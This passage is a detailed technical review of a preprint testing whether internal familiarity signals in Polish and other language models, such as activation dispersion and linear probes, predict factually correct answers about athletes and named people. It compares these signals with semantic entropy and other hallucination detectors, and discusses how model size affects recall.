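The test needs a single label per athlete, but each athlete has five graded answers. Brzezinka tried three cut-offs, counting an athlete as right if at least three, at least four, or all five answers were correct. With four models, that makes twelve tests, of which eight meet his minimum of eight athletes in each group. The table shows the best layer for each method and, for dispersion, the better of IPR and activation entropy.

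| Bielik model | Correct answers required | Athletes wrong / right | Dispersion | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4 of 5 | 31 / 11 | 0.716 | 0.824 |
| 1.5B | 3 of 5 | 23 / 19 | 0.698 | 0.584 |
| 4.5B | 5 of 5 | 26 / 16 | 0.748 | 0.762 |
| 4.5B | 4 of 5 | 17 / 25 | 0.735 | 0.807 |
| Minitron-7B | 5 of 5 | 18 / 24 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Minitron-7B | 4 of 5 | 12 / 30 | 0.703 | 0.897 |
| Minitron-7B | 3 of 5 | 8 / 34 | 0.777 | 0.772 |
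| 11B | 5 of 5 | 9 / 33 | 0.681 | 0.929 |

The probe's scores depend heavily on the cut-off, which is the number of correct answers required. In Minitron-7B, the score rises from 0.706 to 0.897 and then falls to 0.772 as the cut-off drops from five to three, although the activations are the same each time. If the probe had found a reliable sign of correctness, its scores should not vary this much with the cut-off.

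Dispersion's scores are steadier but never high. In the 11B model it scored 0.681, slightly below the 0.701 of first-token entropy, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. Dispersion's best layer was the second of 50 in that model and the first in one of the 4.5B tests. The model has had little opportunity to retrieve facts about the athlete that early in the network, and Brzezinka takes these layers as a sign that the scores are noise.

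The highest dispersion score of all, 0.919, comes from one of the four tests he set aside. It rests on six wrong athletes.

### Too few athletes to settle the question

The 11B test has nine athletes with wrong answers and 33 with right answers, which makes 297 pairs. Moving one athlete with a wrong answer from one end of the ranking to the other changes the AUROC by 0.11. With groups of this size, a score unrelated to correctness reaches a separability of about 0.72 at a given layer one time in twenty, compared with 0.62 for the 84 names in the famous-versus-invented test. The 0.681 for dispersion is the highest of 100 scores (two measures at 50 layers), yet it is below the 0.72 that an unrelated score can reach by chance at a single layer.

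Here Brzezinka shuffled the labels once per test instead of repeating his full permutation test, and he acknowledges that this sets the threshold too low. The full test, on 84 names, gave thresholds of 0.70 to 0.74. If these rise in proportion to the extra noise in the smaller groups here, they would be roughly 0.79 to 0.87 for dispersion and 0.82 to 0.90 for the probe. By this estimate, no dispersion score in the table passes, but the probe passes twice, with 0.897 in Minitron-7B and 0.929 in the 11B model. The 0.897 depends on one cut-off, as the table shows. The 0.929 fell to 0.805 at the next cut-off, though only five athletes then counted as wrong. Brzezinka calls it suggestive rather than established, which seems right.

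These results don't rule out that dispersion contains some information about correctness. Suppose its true AUROC at some layer were a modest but useful 0.7. With wrong answers for nine athletes and right answers for 33, the measured value could easily fall anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, so this test would often miss the effect.

The labels also add noise. If a model describes an athlete correctly 90% of the time, it gets all five answers right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the strictest cut-off would label that athlete wrong about two times in five. That cut-off also puts an athlete with four correct answers in the same group as one with none. This noise pulls any real signal towards 0.5. The study supports the conclusion that nobody has demonstrated a correctness signal in dispersion among famous athletes, but a much larger set of famous names could still reveal one.

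### Semantic entropy

Brzezinka also tested how well semantic entropy predicts correctness. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that semantic entropy compares answers by meaning because a model can word the same claim in many ways, so variety in wording alone is little evidence of uncertainty.

The calculation has three steps:

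1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. In the Bielik study, another language model put two answers together if each implied the other.
3. Take the entropy of the groups' shares, −Σ q log q, where q is the share of answers in a group.

Suppose three of five answers call Lewandowski a Polish footballer and two add that he won a world championship. The two groups have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.67 nats. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. Many names have the same entropy because five answers allow only seven different values.

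Semantic entropy measures consistency rather than truth. If all five answers credited Lewandowski with the same false title, it would be 0.

In the 11B model, the average was 0.26 for famous athletes, 1.29 for obscure ones and 0.97 for invented ones, so the model was more consistent about invented athletes than about obscure ones. Across the four models, semantic entropy separated famous from obscure athletes with scores of 0.831 to 0.932, which were higher than its scores for separating famous from invented ones.

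For correctness, semantic entropy scored 0.776 in the 4.5B model, 0.829 in Minitron-7B and 0.872 in the 11B model. The smallest model has no score because, under the strict judge, it described no athlete correctly in all five answers. Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy works better for correctness, "where dispersion fails".

### A detector of fame would do as well

That conclusion compares two different tests. Dispersion scored 0.681 in the 11B model on only the 42 famous athletes, while semantic entropy scored 0.872 on all 126, including 84 obscure and invented ones that the models almost never describe correctly. Adding those 84 makes the test much easier, because any measure that separates famous names from the rest will also separate right answers from wrong ones.

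How much easier can be worked out from the counts. The 11B model described 19 athletes correctly in all five answers under the strict judge, and all 19 were famous. That leaves 107 wrong ones, of whom 84 were obscure or invented and 23 were famous. Now imagine a detector that gives every famous name a score of 1 and every other name a score of 0. Each of the 19 outranks all 84 unfamiliar names and ties with the 23 famous ones. A tie counts as half a success, so

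AUROC = (84 + 23/2) / 107 = 95.5 / 107 ≈ 0.89

This detector has no information about which famous athletes the model gets right, yet it beats semantic entropy. It also does so in the 4.5B model, which gets two athletes right, and in Minitron-7B, which gets ten right.

| Bielik model | Semantic entropy, all 126 athletes | Fame alone, all 126 athletes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5B | 0.776 | 0.84 |
| Minitron-7B | 0.829 | 0.86 |
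| 11B | 0.872 | 0.89 |

The calculation assumes that the labels come from the strict judge. The preprint doesn't state this, but it fits the missing score for the 1.5B model, since the soft judge did find some athletes whom that model always described correctly. The calculation also assumes that no obscure athlete counts as right, which is likely because Brzezinka had only the answers about famous athletes graded. The preprint gives the number of athletes as 126 in one place and 123 in another, but the result for the 11B model is 0.89 either way.

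Dispersion would probably do about as well as semantic entropy on the pooled test. In the 11B model, it separated famous athletes from obscure ones with a score of 0.971 and from invented ones with a score of 0.972. If it ranked the famous athletes at random among themselves, it would score about (84 × 0.97 + 11.5) / 107, or 0.87, on the pooled test. This estimate is slightly high because the two figures come from different layers.

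The pooled score also doesn't determine how well semantic entropy would do on the 42 famous athletes alone. To reach 0.872, a correct athlete has to win about 93 of its 107 comparisons on average. If it won all 84 against unfamiliar names, it would need to win only nine of the 23 against famous ones, which would give a score of 0.40 on the famous athletes. If correct athletes were no easier to tell from unfamiliar names than famous athletes in general, that score would be about 0.84. Semantic entropy may well be the better guide to correctness, but this comparison doesn't show it. Brzezinka has released the sampled answers, so the score on the famous athletes should be easy to calculate.

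### Every detector on the same names

In a fairer follow-up comparison, Brzezinka scored every method on the same 240 real names. The strict judge graded five answers per name, and a name counted as wrong if most were incorrect. Brzezinka had already chosen the layer for dispersion by how well it separated popular names from invented ones, so the scores aren't inflated by a search for the layer that best predicts correctness.

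The table includes three detectors that use the model's internal states while it writes the answer. *D²HScore* and *EigenTrack* are the adapted versions described earlier. The third, MIND, normally learns from labels generated automatically from Wikipedia text, but Brzezinka trained his version on the graded answers.

| Method | Bielik-11B | PLLuM-12B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
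| Semantic entropy | 0.805 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.761 |
| Linear probe for familiarity | 0.764 | 0.722 | 0.914 | 0.409 |
| Dispersion | 0.675 | 0.656 | 0.866 | 0.262 |
| First-token entropy | 0.661 | 0.629 | 0.441 | 0.355 |
| *D²HScore* | 0.696 | 0.229 | 0.409 | 0.768 |
| *EigenTrack* | 0.684 | 0.490 | 0.503 | 0.748 |
| MIND | 0.528 | 0.858 | 0.782 | 0.778 |

The most useful column is the one for Bielik-11B, where semantic entropy ranks first (confidence interval 0.74 to 0.86) and the familiarity probe is a close second (0.70 to 0.83). Brzezinka found no reliable difference between the best and second-best methods in any of the four models. Dispersion scores lower, but its interval of 0.58 to 0.77 lies above 0.5, so it predicts correctness to some extent for this model.

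This doesn't contradict the result for famous athletes. The 240 names cover the full range of page views, and Bielik-11B is right far more often about the popular ones. A measure of familiarity can therefore predict many of the errors on this list without separating true from false claims about equally famous names. Brzezinka found that familiarity still helped to predict errors after he controlled for page views and the category of the name (p = 0.013 for Bielik-11B and p < 0.001 for Qwen3-14B). But page views are an imperfect measure of what a model has read, so the remaining effect could still reflect familiarity rather than correctness.

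The high scores for Qwen3 are weak evidence because it got only seven of the 240 names mostly right. Each of those seven accounts for a seventh of the AUROC, and the interval for dispersion runs from 0.64 to 1.0. PLLuM got 25 right. MIND scored highest on PLLuM, at 0.858, but came last on Bielik-11B.

### When declining counts as a correct answer

In Gemma-4, the familiarity probe and dispersion score well below 0.5, as if the model were right more often about unfamiliar names. This is because the strict judge often graded "I don't know" as correct. Only Gemma-4 declines to answer, mostly on less familiar names, so those names ended up among the right answers.

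The same grading helps the methods that use the generated answers. Five refusals all mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is low, and low entropy counts as a prediction that the answer is right.

Brzezinka says the judge accepted refusals about 88% of the time, but a later count in the same preprint gives 327 out of 543 (60%). A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, regraded a sample with the same instructions and marked 20% of Gemma-4's answers as correct, compared with the first judge's 37%. The two judges agreed much more closely on the other models.

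Leaving out the refusals removes the reversal but also most of the data. Gemma-4 answered questions about 149 of the real names and got 13 of them mostly right. Brzezinka considers this too few to estimate an AUROC, so the Gemma-4 column is not evidence for or against any of the methods.

### Deciding in advance whether to answer

A score that predicts errors imperfectly can still help a system decide which questions to answer. Researchers measure this with a risk-coverage curve. The system uses the score to rank questions from most to least trustworthy and answers only those above some threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the curve, or AURC, averages the risk over all thresholds, so lower is better.

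Suppose a model answers two of four questions correctly. If a score ranks these two first, the risk is 0 after one question, 0 after two, 1/3 after three and 1/2 after all four, and the AURC is 0.21. If the score ranks them last, the risks are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the AURC is 0.79. Even a perfect ranking doesn't bring the AURC to 0, because at full coverage the system has to answer every question, including the two it gets wrong.

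These are the results from the follow-up, with the error rate if the model answers everything in the last row.

| Method | Bielik-11B | PLLuM-12B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the answer* | | | | |
| Linear probe for familiarity | 0.701 | 0.852 | 0.923 | 0.712 |
| Dispersion | 0.719 | 0.852 | 0.916 | 0.771 |
| First-token entropy | 0.722 | 0.886 | 0.985 | 0.745 |
| *After the answer* | | | | |
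| Semantic entropy | 0.697 | 0.811 | 0.944 | 0.381 |
| MIND | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.967 | 0.353 |
| *EigenTrack* | 0.712 | 0.909 | 0.964 | 0.383 |
| *D²HScore* | 0.728 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.405 |
| No selection | 0.841 | 0.922 | 0.978 | 0.600 |

Averaged over the four models, every method that uses the answer beats the probe, with AURCs of 0.708 to 0.773 against 0.797 (lower is better). Nearly all of that advantage comes from Gemma-4 and its refusals. When Brzezinka excluded the refusals, Gemma-4's error rate rose to 0.90 and no method helped much, with AURCs between 0.83 and 0.93. Over the other three models, semantic entropy averages 0.817, the probe 0.825 and dispersion 0.829, while the remaining three answer-based methods average 0.862 or more. On this task, dispersion is therefore about as good as methods that need a finished answer.

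The gains are still limited. Bielik-11B gets 269 of 320 names wrong, an error rate of 0.841. A perfect ranking would then have an AURC of about 0.55, and dispersion and the probe close a little less than half the gap between 0.841 and that value. The total is 320, so this test includes the 80 invented names, for which any biography is wrong. Some of the improvement must therefore come from detecting invented names rather than predicting errors about real ones.

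Brzezinka also reports that, on Bielik, the probe outperformed a ranking by page views alone, with an AURC of 0.662 against 0.606. A lower AURC is better, so page views did better by these figures, unless he printed them in the wrong order. Anyone who has a popularity count for the name may therefore not need to look inside the model.

The clear advantage of dispersion and the probe is that they are available early enough for a system to send a question to a search engine before answering. Semantic entropy is available only after the system has generated five answers, which it may then discard.

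To act on a score, the system also needs a threshold for triggering a search. The probe estimates whether the name is real, so its output can't be used directly as the probability of an error. The average gap between its stated probability and the actual error rate was 0.41 to 0.64. After Brzezinka refitted the scale to graded answers, the gap was at most 0.063. A gap that small isn't strong evidence of useful predictions, because when nearly every answer is wrong, predicting the same high error rate for every name also gives a tiny gap.

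### Detectors trained on right and wrong answers

Dispersion and the familiarity probe were never fitted to correctness, but Ferrando and colleagues searched a small Gemma chat model for SAE latents whose activity differs before right and wrong answers. They left out questions the model declined and read the activations at the tokens that close the user's message. The best latent reached an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause investigators have not yet established.

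Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) made a similar measurement in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of the question, once over the questions the model answered correctly and once over the rest, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They calculated this direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the question text alone. The table gives the range over the six models.

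| Questions | Direction in the activations | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| A notable person's birth year | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

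On TriviaQA, the text-only classifier did better than the direction in five of the six models, so much of what predicts an error there is in the question itself. On cities and birth years, the direction did better in every model, which is good evidence that it carries information about what each model can answer. The direction was close to useless for word problems, where an error can arise at any step of the working.

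Part of that information is probably familiarity. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues examined one model's highest and lowest scores on birth-year questions. The correct answers with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A. A. Milne also scored very high, but the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. As with Lewandowski, the name is famous but the answer is wrong. The "I don't know" answers scored lowest. The study counted them as wrong, which makes the direction look somewhat better at predicting false statements than it is.

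The direction already worked well when calculated from 160 questions, and larger models needed fewer examples. Brzezinka's probe for correctness had 42 athletes, so its scores may be erratic partly because it had too few examples.

Reading the model's activations while it writes seems to give much better results. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to mark each token of an answer as part of a supported or an invented entity. The answers came from several models, and a version of Claude with web search supplied the labels. On TriviaQA, their linear probe scored 0.948 for Llama-3.3-70B, while the question-only direction had scored 0.826 for the same model. The two studies used different training data and methods, so when the activations were read may not explain the whole difference.

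In long answers, the linear probe scored 0.867 for the same model, while semantic entropy scored 0.714. A version of the probe that also trained small additions to the model's weights scored 0.905. At a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of supported entities, this version caught about 72% of invented ones. Obeso and colleagues don't consider this good enough for practical use. When they made a model stop as soon as the probe's score rose too high, meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

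The labels are also imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

These probes also weren't designed for false statements that connect real things in the wrong way. Obeso and colleagues point out that many false statements are of this kind, so there is no invented entity to find. For example, Lewandowski and the world championship both exist, but the claim that he won it is false. The researchers' labelling system sometimes marks a whole phrase in such cases, which gives the probe some examples to learn from.

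*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) provides a public test for errors in biographies. It divides 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 into 18,785 short units, such as a name, a date or an occupation, and labels 15% of the units as false. In the first six words of a sentence, 9% of words were false, compared with 36% in the last six. Names of people had the lowest error rate of any kind of named entity, at 13%, probably because the prompt supplied the subject's name. Most errors are therefore in later details, which the model has not yet written at the prompt point.

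Yeh and colleagues used 17 models to compute uncertainty scores for these biographies. Scores based on the probability of single tokens flagged too many true details, since a specific name or date can be improbable and still correct. Scores that took the surrounding text into account did better, but all of them did poorly on biographies with few errors. The choice of score mattered more than the size of the model.

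*Enoki* (2026) reports newer results on the same biographies. Its method splits the text into fact-like statements, checks them and maps the results back to the words of the answer. The best version had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.776 for GPT-5.2 prompted to find the errors and 0.634 to 0.720 for smaller models trained as detectors. It also raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 for the errors it found, with an average precision (the typical share of flagged details that are false) of 0.55 compared with 0.37.

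## How do familiarity and reliability change with model size?

In the Bielik study, larger models gave far more correct answers about famous athletes, but dispersion separated famous from invented names about equally well at every size. Brzezinka describes this as two scaling curves, one for familiarity and one for reliability. The table shows each model's better dispersion score for athletes and the number of famous athletes, out of 42, that it described correctly. The counts depend on the judge and on how many of the five answers had to be correct.

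| Bielik model | Dispersion, famous vs invented | Strict judge, all 5 | Soft judge, all 5 | Soft judge, at least 4 | Soft judge, at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 19 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| Minitron-7B | 0.957 | 10 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 | 33 | 37 | 41 |

Brzezinka concludes that the curves "cannot be two views of one underlying quantity". This conclusion holds only if familiarity really stays level while reliability rises, and if a single quantity could not produce both patterns.

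### Is familiarity really flat?

An AUROC can't exceed 1.0, so one of 0.95 or more has little room to rise. If the scores of famous and invented names each follow a bell curve, with averages three standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.983. Doubling that distance raises it only to just under 1.0. A model could therefore become much more familiar with famous names while the AUROC hardly changed, and Brzezinka accepts that his test can't rule this out.

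The correlation between a model's familiarity scores and a name's page views has more room to increase. These are the follow-up's figures for all twelve models, averaged over the four categories.

| Family | Model | Dispersion | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5B | 0.367 | 0.351 |
| | 4.5B | 0.434 | 0.431 |
| | Minitron-7B | 0.405 | 0.441 |
| | 11B | 0.381 | 0.567 |
| PLLuM | 4B | −0.002 | 0.294 |
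| | 8B | 0.280 | 0.359 |
| | 12B | 0.273 | 0.277 |
| Gemma-4 | E4B | 0.111 | 0.093 |
| | 12B | 0.189 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| | 4B | 0.164 | −0.005 |
| | 14B | 0.130 | 0.111 |

In Bielik, the probe's correlation rises with every step up in model size, by 0.216 in total. Each figure is the average of four correlations, each measured over 300 names, so its sampling error is only about 0.03. On this harder test, familiarity seems to grow with size.

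Dispersion's correlation, by contrast, is 0.367 in the smallest Bielik model and 0.381 in the largest, a difference well within the sampling error. The larger model's residual stream apparently holds more information about how popular a name is, but this doesn't change how widely activity spreads over the neurons. Width alone can't explain the probe's increase. The residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide in the 11B model and 1,536 in the smallest, which might give the probe an advantage in the 11B model, but the probe reaches only 0.441 in Minitron-7B, which has the same width as the 11B model.

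The other families don't show the same growth. Qwen3-14B has about eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, yet the probe's correlation is close to zero in both. In Gemma-4, the correlation is the same at both sizes. PLLuM's 8B and 12B models come from different starting models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Across the twelve models, Polish training predicts the correlation much better than size does. A larger model may become more familiar with Polish names only if its training text contains enough about them.

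Even on the easier test, scores rise with model size in some families. In Gemma-4, dispersion and the probe both did better in the larger model, and in Bielik itself, logit-lens entropy improved greatly with size. The curve in the first table is therefore flat because of the easy test and the choice of measure, so it isn't evidence that familiarity stops growing at 1.5 billion parameters.

### How steep is the rise in correct answers?

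Requiring five correct answers out of five exaggerates the improvement with model size. If every athlete were equally difficult and the answers were independent, a model that answered correctly with probability p would get all five answers right for about 42 × p⁵ athletes. The strict judge's counts of 2, 10 and 19 would then correspond to a p of about 0.54, 0.75 and 0.85. The count rises almost tenfold from the 4.5B to the 11B model, but p rises by a factor of only about 1.6. The smallest model's p can't be estimated precisely from its count of 0, because even a model with a p of 0.58 would score 0 more than one time in twenty.

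Some athletes must be much easier for the 1.5B model than others, so the formula overestimates the model's accuracy. The soft judge counted six athletes with five correct answers. If all athletes were equally difficult, that would imply a p of 0.68, and about 34 athletes should have at least three correct answers, but only 19 do.

Combining the three cut-offs gives a better estimate. In the 1.5B model, six athletes have five correct answers each, five have four and eight have three, for a total of 74. The other 23 athletes have at most two each, which adds between 0 and 46, so the model got between 74 and 120 of its 210 answers right. The same calculation for each model gives these ranges.

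| Bielik model | Share of answers correct, soft judge |
|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35–57% |
| 4.5B | 71–77% |
| Minitron-7B | 74–82% |
| 11B | 92–93% |

Reliability rises a lot with model size. These ranges place a large part of the increase between 1.5B and 4.5B, although the strict judge's count hardly changes there. The strict count rises mostly above 4.5B because a model has to be right most of the time before five correct answers in a row become common.

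The grading may also affect the steepness. The strict judge counted some answers as failures only because they were truncated or its verdict was unreadable, and Brzezinka doesn't say how many of these each model had. If the smaller models wrote longer answers, the 64-token limit would have made them look less reliable than they were. The soft judge's counts are better evidence because it allowed for truncation and Brzezinka's hand check covered three of the four sizes.

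Both judges were the same Claude model with different instructions, so they could make the same mistakes about Polish sport. In the follow-up, Brzezinka had GPT-5.2 regrade 960 answers. It agreed with Claude on 89.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.646 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But this check covered only the largest model of each family, so it doesn't test whether the rise with size depends on the judge.

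Semantic entropy is a partial check, because measuring it doesn't require judging whether an answer is true. For famous athletes, it averaged 0.91 in the 1.5B model, 0.59 in the 4.5B model, 0.67 in Minitron-7B and 0.26 in the 11B model. Larger models therefore contradict themselves less about famous people, as expected if they know more. But the average for invented athletes also fell, from 1.42 to 0.97, so some of the added consistency doesn't come from knowledge. Another Claude model grouped the answers, so this check isn't fully independent either.

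Minitron-7B is hard to compare with the other models because it is compressed. It may have kept facts that an ordinary model of its size would not have learned, or lost some in the pruning. It falls between its neighbours on three of the four counts but below the 4.5B model on the most lenient one. Without it, the curve has three points. The two smaller models also use a different tokenizer from the two larger ones, so size isn't the only difference between them.

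Models of similar size can also differ greatly in reliability. For the most popular tenth of real names in the follow-up, Bielik-11B answered correctly 68% of the time, PLLuM-12B 43% and Qwen3-14B 16%. For the least popular tenth, Bielik-11B's accuracy was only 6%. Training data seems to matter more for Polish names than a few billion extra parameters.

The larger Gemma-4 model was consistently right about only four more of the famous athletes than the smaller one. Even this small gap may not reflect a difference in knowledge, because the strict judge often marked the larger model's refusals as correct.

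Brzezinka also suggests that the ability to decline emerges with scale, because both of Bielik's refusals came from its largest model, the 11B. Two refusals are too few to show this, since both would come from the 11B model one time in sixteen even if all four models were equally likely to refuse. That model also never declined on the follow-up's list.

### Recall as a function of size and frequency

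In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how model size and exposure to a topic jointly affect factual recall. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "Health" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". SourceVerify, an automated service, compared the details of 8,913 references with scholarly databases, and a language model judged whether each reference was relevant. They multiplied the two resulting scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

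The researchers had no access to the training data, so they estimated exposure from the number of works about each topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications. They fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters, which must be in billions for the coefficients to make sense. S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fit used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all of them dense (they use every parameter for every token). The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points.

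Smith and colleagues use an idea called superposition to motivate the formula, but they do not derive the formula from it. A model has more facts to store than it has independent directions in its activations, so the directions for different facts overlap and interfere. A fact that appears often in training leaves a stronger signal, and a larger model has more directions and so less interference. On this account, the model recalls a fact when its signal is strong enough relative to the interference.

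The formula gives the following predictions for two topics at different model sizes.

| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 11 billion | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

Down each column, exposure stays fixed while model size increases. For the more common topic, quality almost triples between the sizes of the smallest and largest Bielik models. If a familiarity score depended only on how often a name appeared in training, a small model would therefore make more errors than a large one at the same score. A developer who set a threshold for one model would have to check it against graded answers before using it for another size.

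The formula can't predict Bielik's accuracy directly, because a reference has to match in its title, authors, year and other details, while the soft judge could accept a short and incomplete biography. S also doesn't measure familiarity inside the model. As Smith and colleagues concede, a topic with more publications also has more distinct facts to learn, so the count combines the number of facts with how often each one appeared in the training data.

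They therefore also looked at individual papers. If frequent exposure makes a paper easier to recall, small models should mostly recall famous papers, and larger models should also recall obscure ones. The results fit this. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B.

Very small models tend to fill in a template instead of recalling anything. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book by Robert Dahl with different publication years. Qwen3 8B named an author called Smith in all 24 topics. A model makes a similar error when it writes a fluent biography of an invented athlete.

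The remaining 40% of the variation includes large differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.322 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.054, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.607 and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.446. The formula is unreliable far outside the fitted range. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarest topic, which has 32 works. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and both figures are roughly 80 or more times the size of the largest model in the fit.

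Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so he has a financial interest in the tool that graded the references. His four co-authors ran the comparison with human reviewers, who agreed with SourceVerify on 94.4% of ratings. All the disagreements were over real papers that SourceVerify had failed to confirm, so it may understate recall but is unlikely to have counted invented papers as real.

Other studies also find that factual knowledge increases with size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li asked models 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The logarithm of model size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, which suggests that better training methods don't compensate for limited room to store facts. Part of the fit comes from the choice of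 questions, however, because Li dropped those that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that size explains 81% of the variation in factual knowledge, and that this knowledge rises about twice as fast with size as linguistic competence.

### One quantity can produce both curves

Li found that accuracy in each tier follows its own S-shaped curve as models grow. Models answer nearly all the easy questions at a size where they still fail most of the obscure ones. The curves for two tiers can therefore look very different over the same range of sizes, even though both measure stored facts.

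The same could be true of recognising a name and describing its bearer. Smith and colleagues' formula adds the effects of size and exposure into a single number, then applies the S-shaped curve. Suppose recognition depends on that same number but is much easier, so we add 6 to the number before applying the curve. For a topic with a million works, recognition then rises from 0.98 in a 1.5B model to 0.99 in an 11B model, while recall rises from 0.10 to 0.29. Recognition appears to change much less with model size than recall does, even though the same number determines both.

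The figure of 6 is arbitrary. The example shows that familiarity and reliability could be one quantity even though Brzezinka's curves have different shapes, but it doesn't show that they are. Evidence that they are separate has to come from comparing right and wrong answers about equally familiar names within one model, and his test of that kind had only 42 athletes.

### Models above 14 billion parameters

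The largest model in either of Brzezinka's preprints is Qwen3-14B. No published study appears to have measured how widely neuron activity spreads for familiar and unfamiliar names in a larger model. Smith and colleagues' largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B, although it uses only 49 billion of them for each token.

Three studies of larger models come close but measure something else:

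- Jin and colleagues included Llama-3.1-70B in their work on the concentration of the final residual stream, but they varied the difficulty of tasks, not the familiarity of names.
- *H-Neurons* (2025) tested classifiers that predict hallucinations from selected neurons, including on questions about fabricated things. In Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier used about one neuron in 100,000. A signal in so few neurons could leave the spread of a whole layer almost unchanged.
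- *PARALLAX* (2026) compared hallucination detectors on twelve architectures, up to Llama-3.3-70B. One of them measures how much each activation varies across ten sampled answers, which is different from how activity spreads across neurons in one pass.

*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) measured how well the signals models carry about their own correctness separate right answers from wrong ones at different model sizes. The AUROC was close to chance at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.78 at 7 billion. It then stayed between 0.73 and 0.83 up to 72 billion on most tests, but fell to 0.67 on one set of questions at the largest size. Each figure comes from only 200 questions, so small differences mean little. Beyond 7 billion parameters, models may therefore recall more facts as they grow, while their remaining errors stay about as hard to predict.

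*PARALLAX* extracted internal states from a 70-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor by storing the model's parameters at 4-bit precision. Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle to measuring dispersion at this size. However, rounding the parameters this coarsely could itself alter dispersion, so researchers would first have to compare full and reduced precision on a smaller model.

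## Should familiarity and reliability be expected to coincide?

Familiarity and reliability can be expected to go together to some extent, because the training text that makes a name familiar to a model often also contains the facts needed for a correct answer. But a name may become familiar well before the model has learned much about the person or thing it refers to, and text that mentions the name may not contain the fact that someone later asks about.

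### Correct answers and popularity

Brzezinka traces the frequency account to two studies from 2023. Alex Mallen and colleagues found that models recall facts more accurately about popular entities, and Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models have difficulty learning facts that few documents support. He reads both as predicting that a model will recognise a name long before it has reliable facts about the entity.

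In his follow-up, Bielik-11B's share of correct answers rose steadily with popularity, from 0.06 in the lowest of ten page-view bands to 0.68 in the highest. Each band had only about 24 names, with five answers per name, so the figure for any single band is rough. The overall trend was nearly the same with either judge. On the answers that GPT-5.2 regraded, the rank correlation between popularity band and correctness was 0.914 with its grades and 0.906 with Claude's.

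The probe's familiarity score for Bielik-11B also rises over the whole range of popularity. Popularity could be raising both familiarity and reliability, so this doesn't show a direct link between them. But Brzezinka found that familiarity still helped predict this model's errors after he controlled for page views (p = 0.013).

The p-value doesn't indicate how large the improvement was, and elsewhere in the preprint Brzezinka describes the question as open. The frequency account would also predict this result if familiarity reflects a model's exposure to a name better than page views do.

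Qwen3-14B fits the account less well. A probe on its activations separates real from invented names quite well, but the model is usually wrong even about the most popular names. It seems to have been trained on enough Polish names to distinguish them from invented ones without learning much about the people.

### Predicting accuracy from a name

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tested whether a model's processing of an entity's name predicts how accurately it will answer questions about that entity. They gave each model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, about three quarters of the way through the network. They then trained a simple probe on these recordings to predict the share of questions about the entity that the model would answer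 correctly. The dataset contained 3,472 entities with about five questions each.

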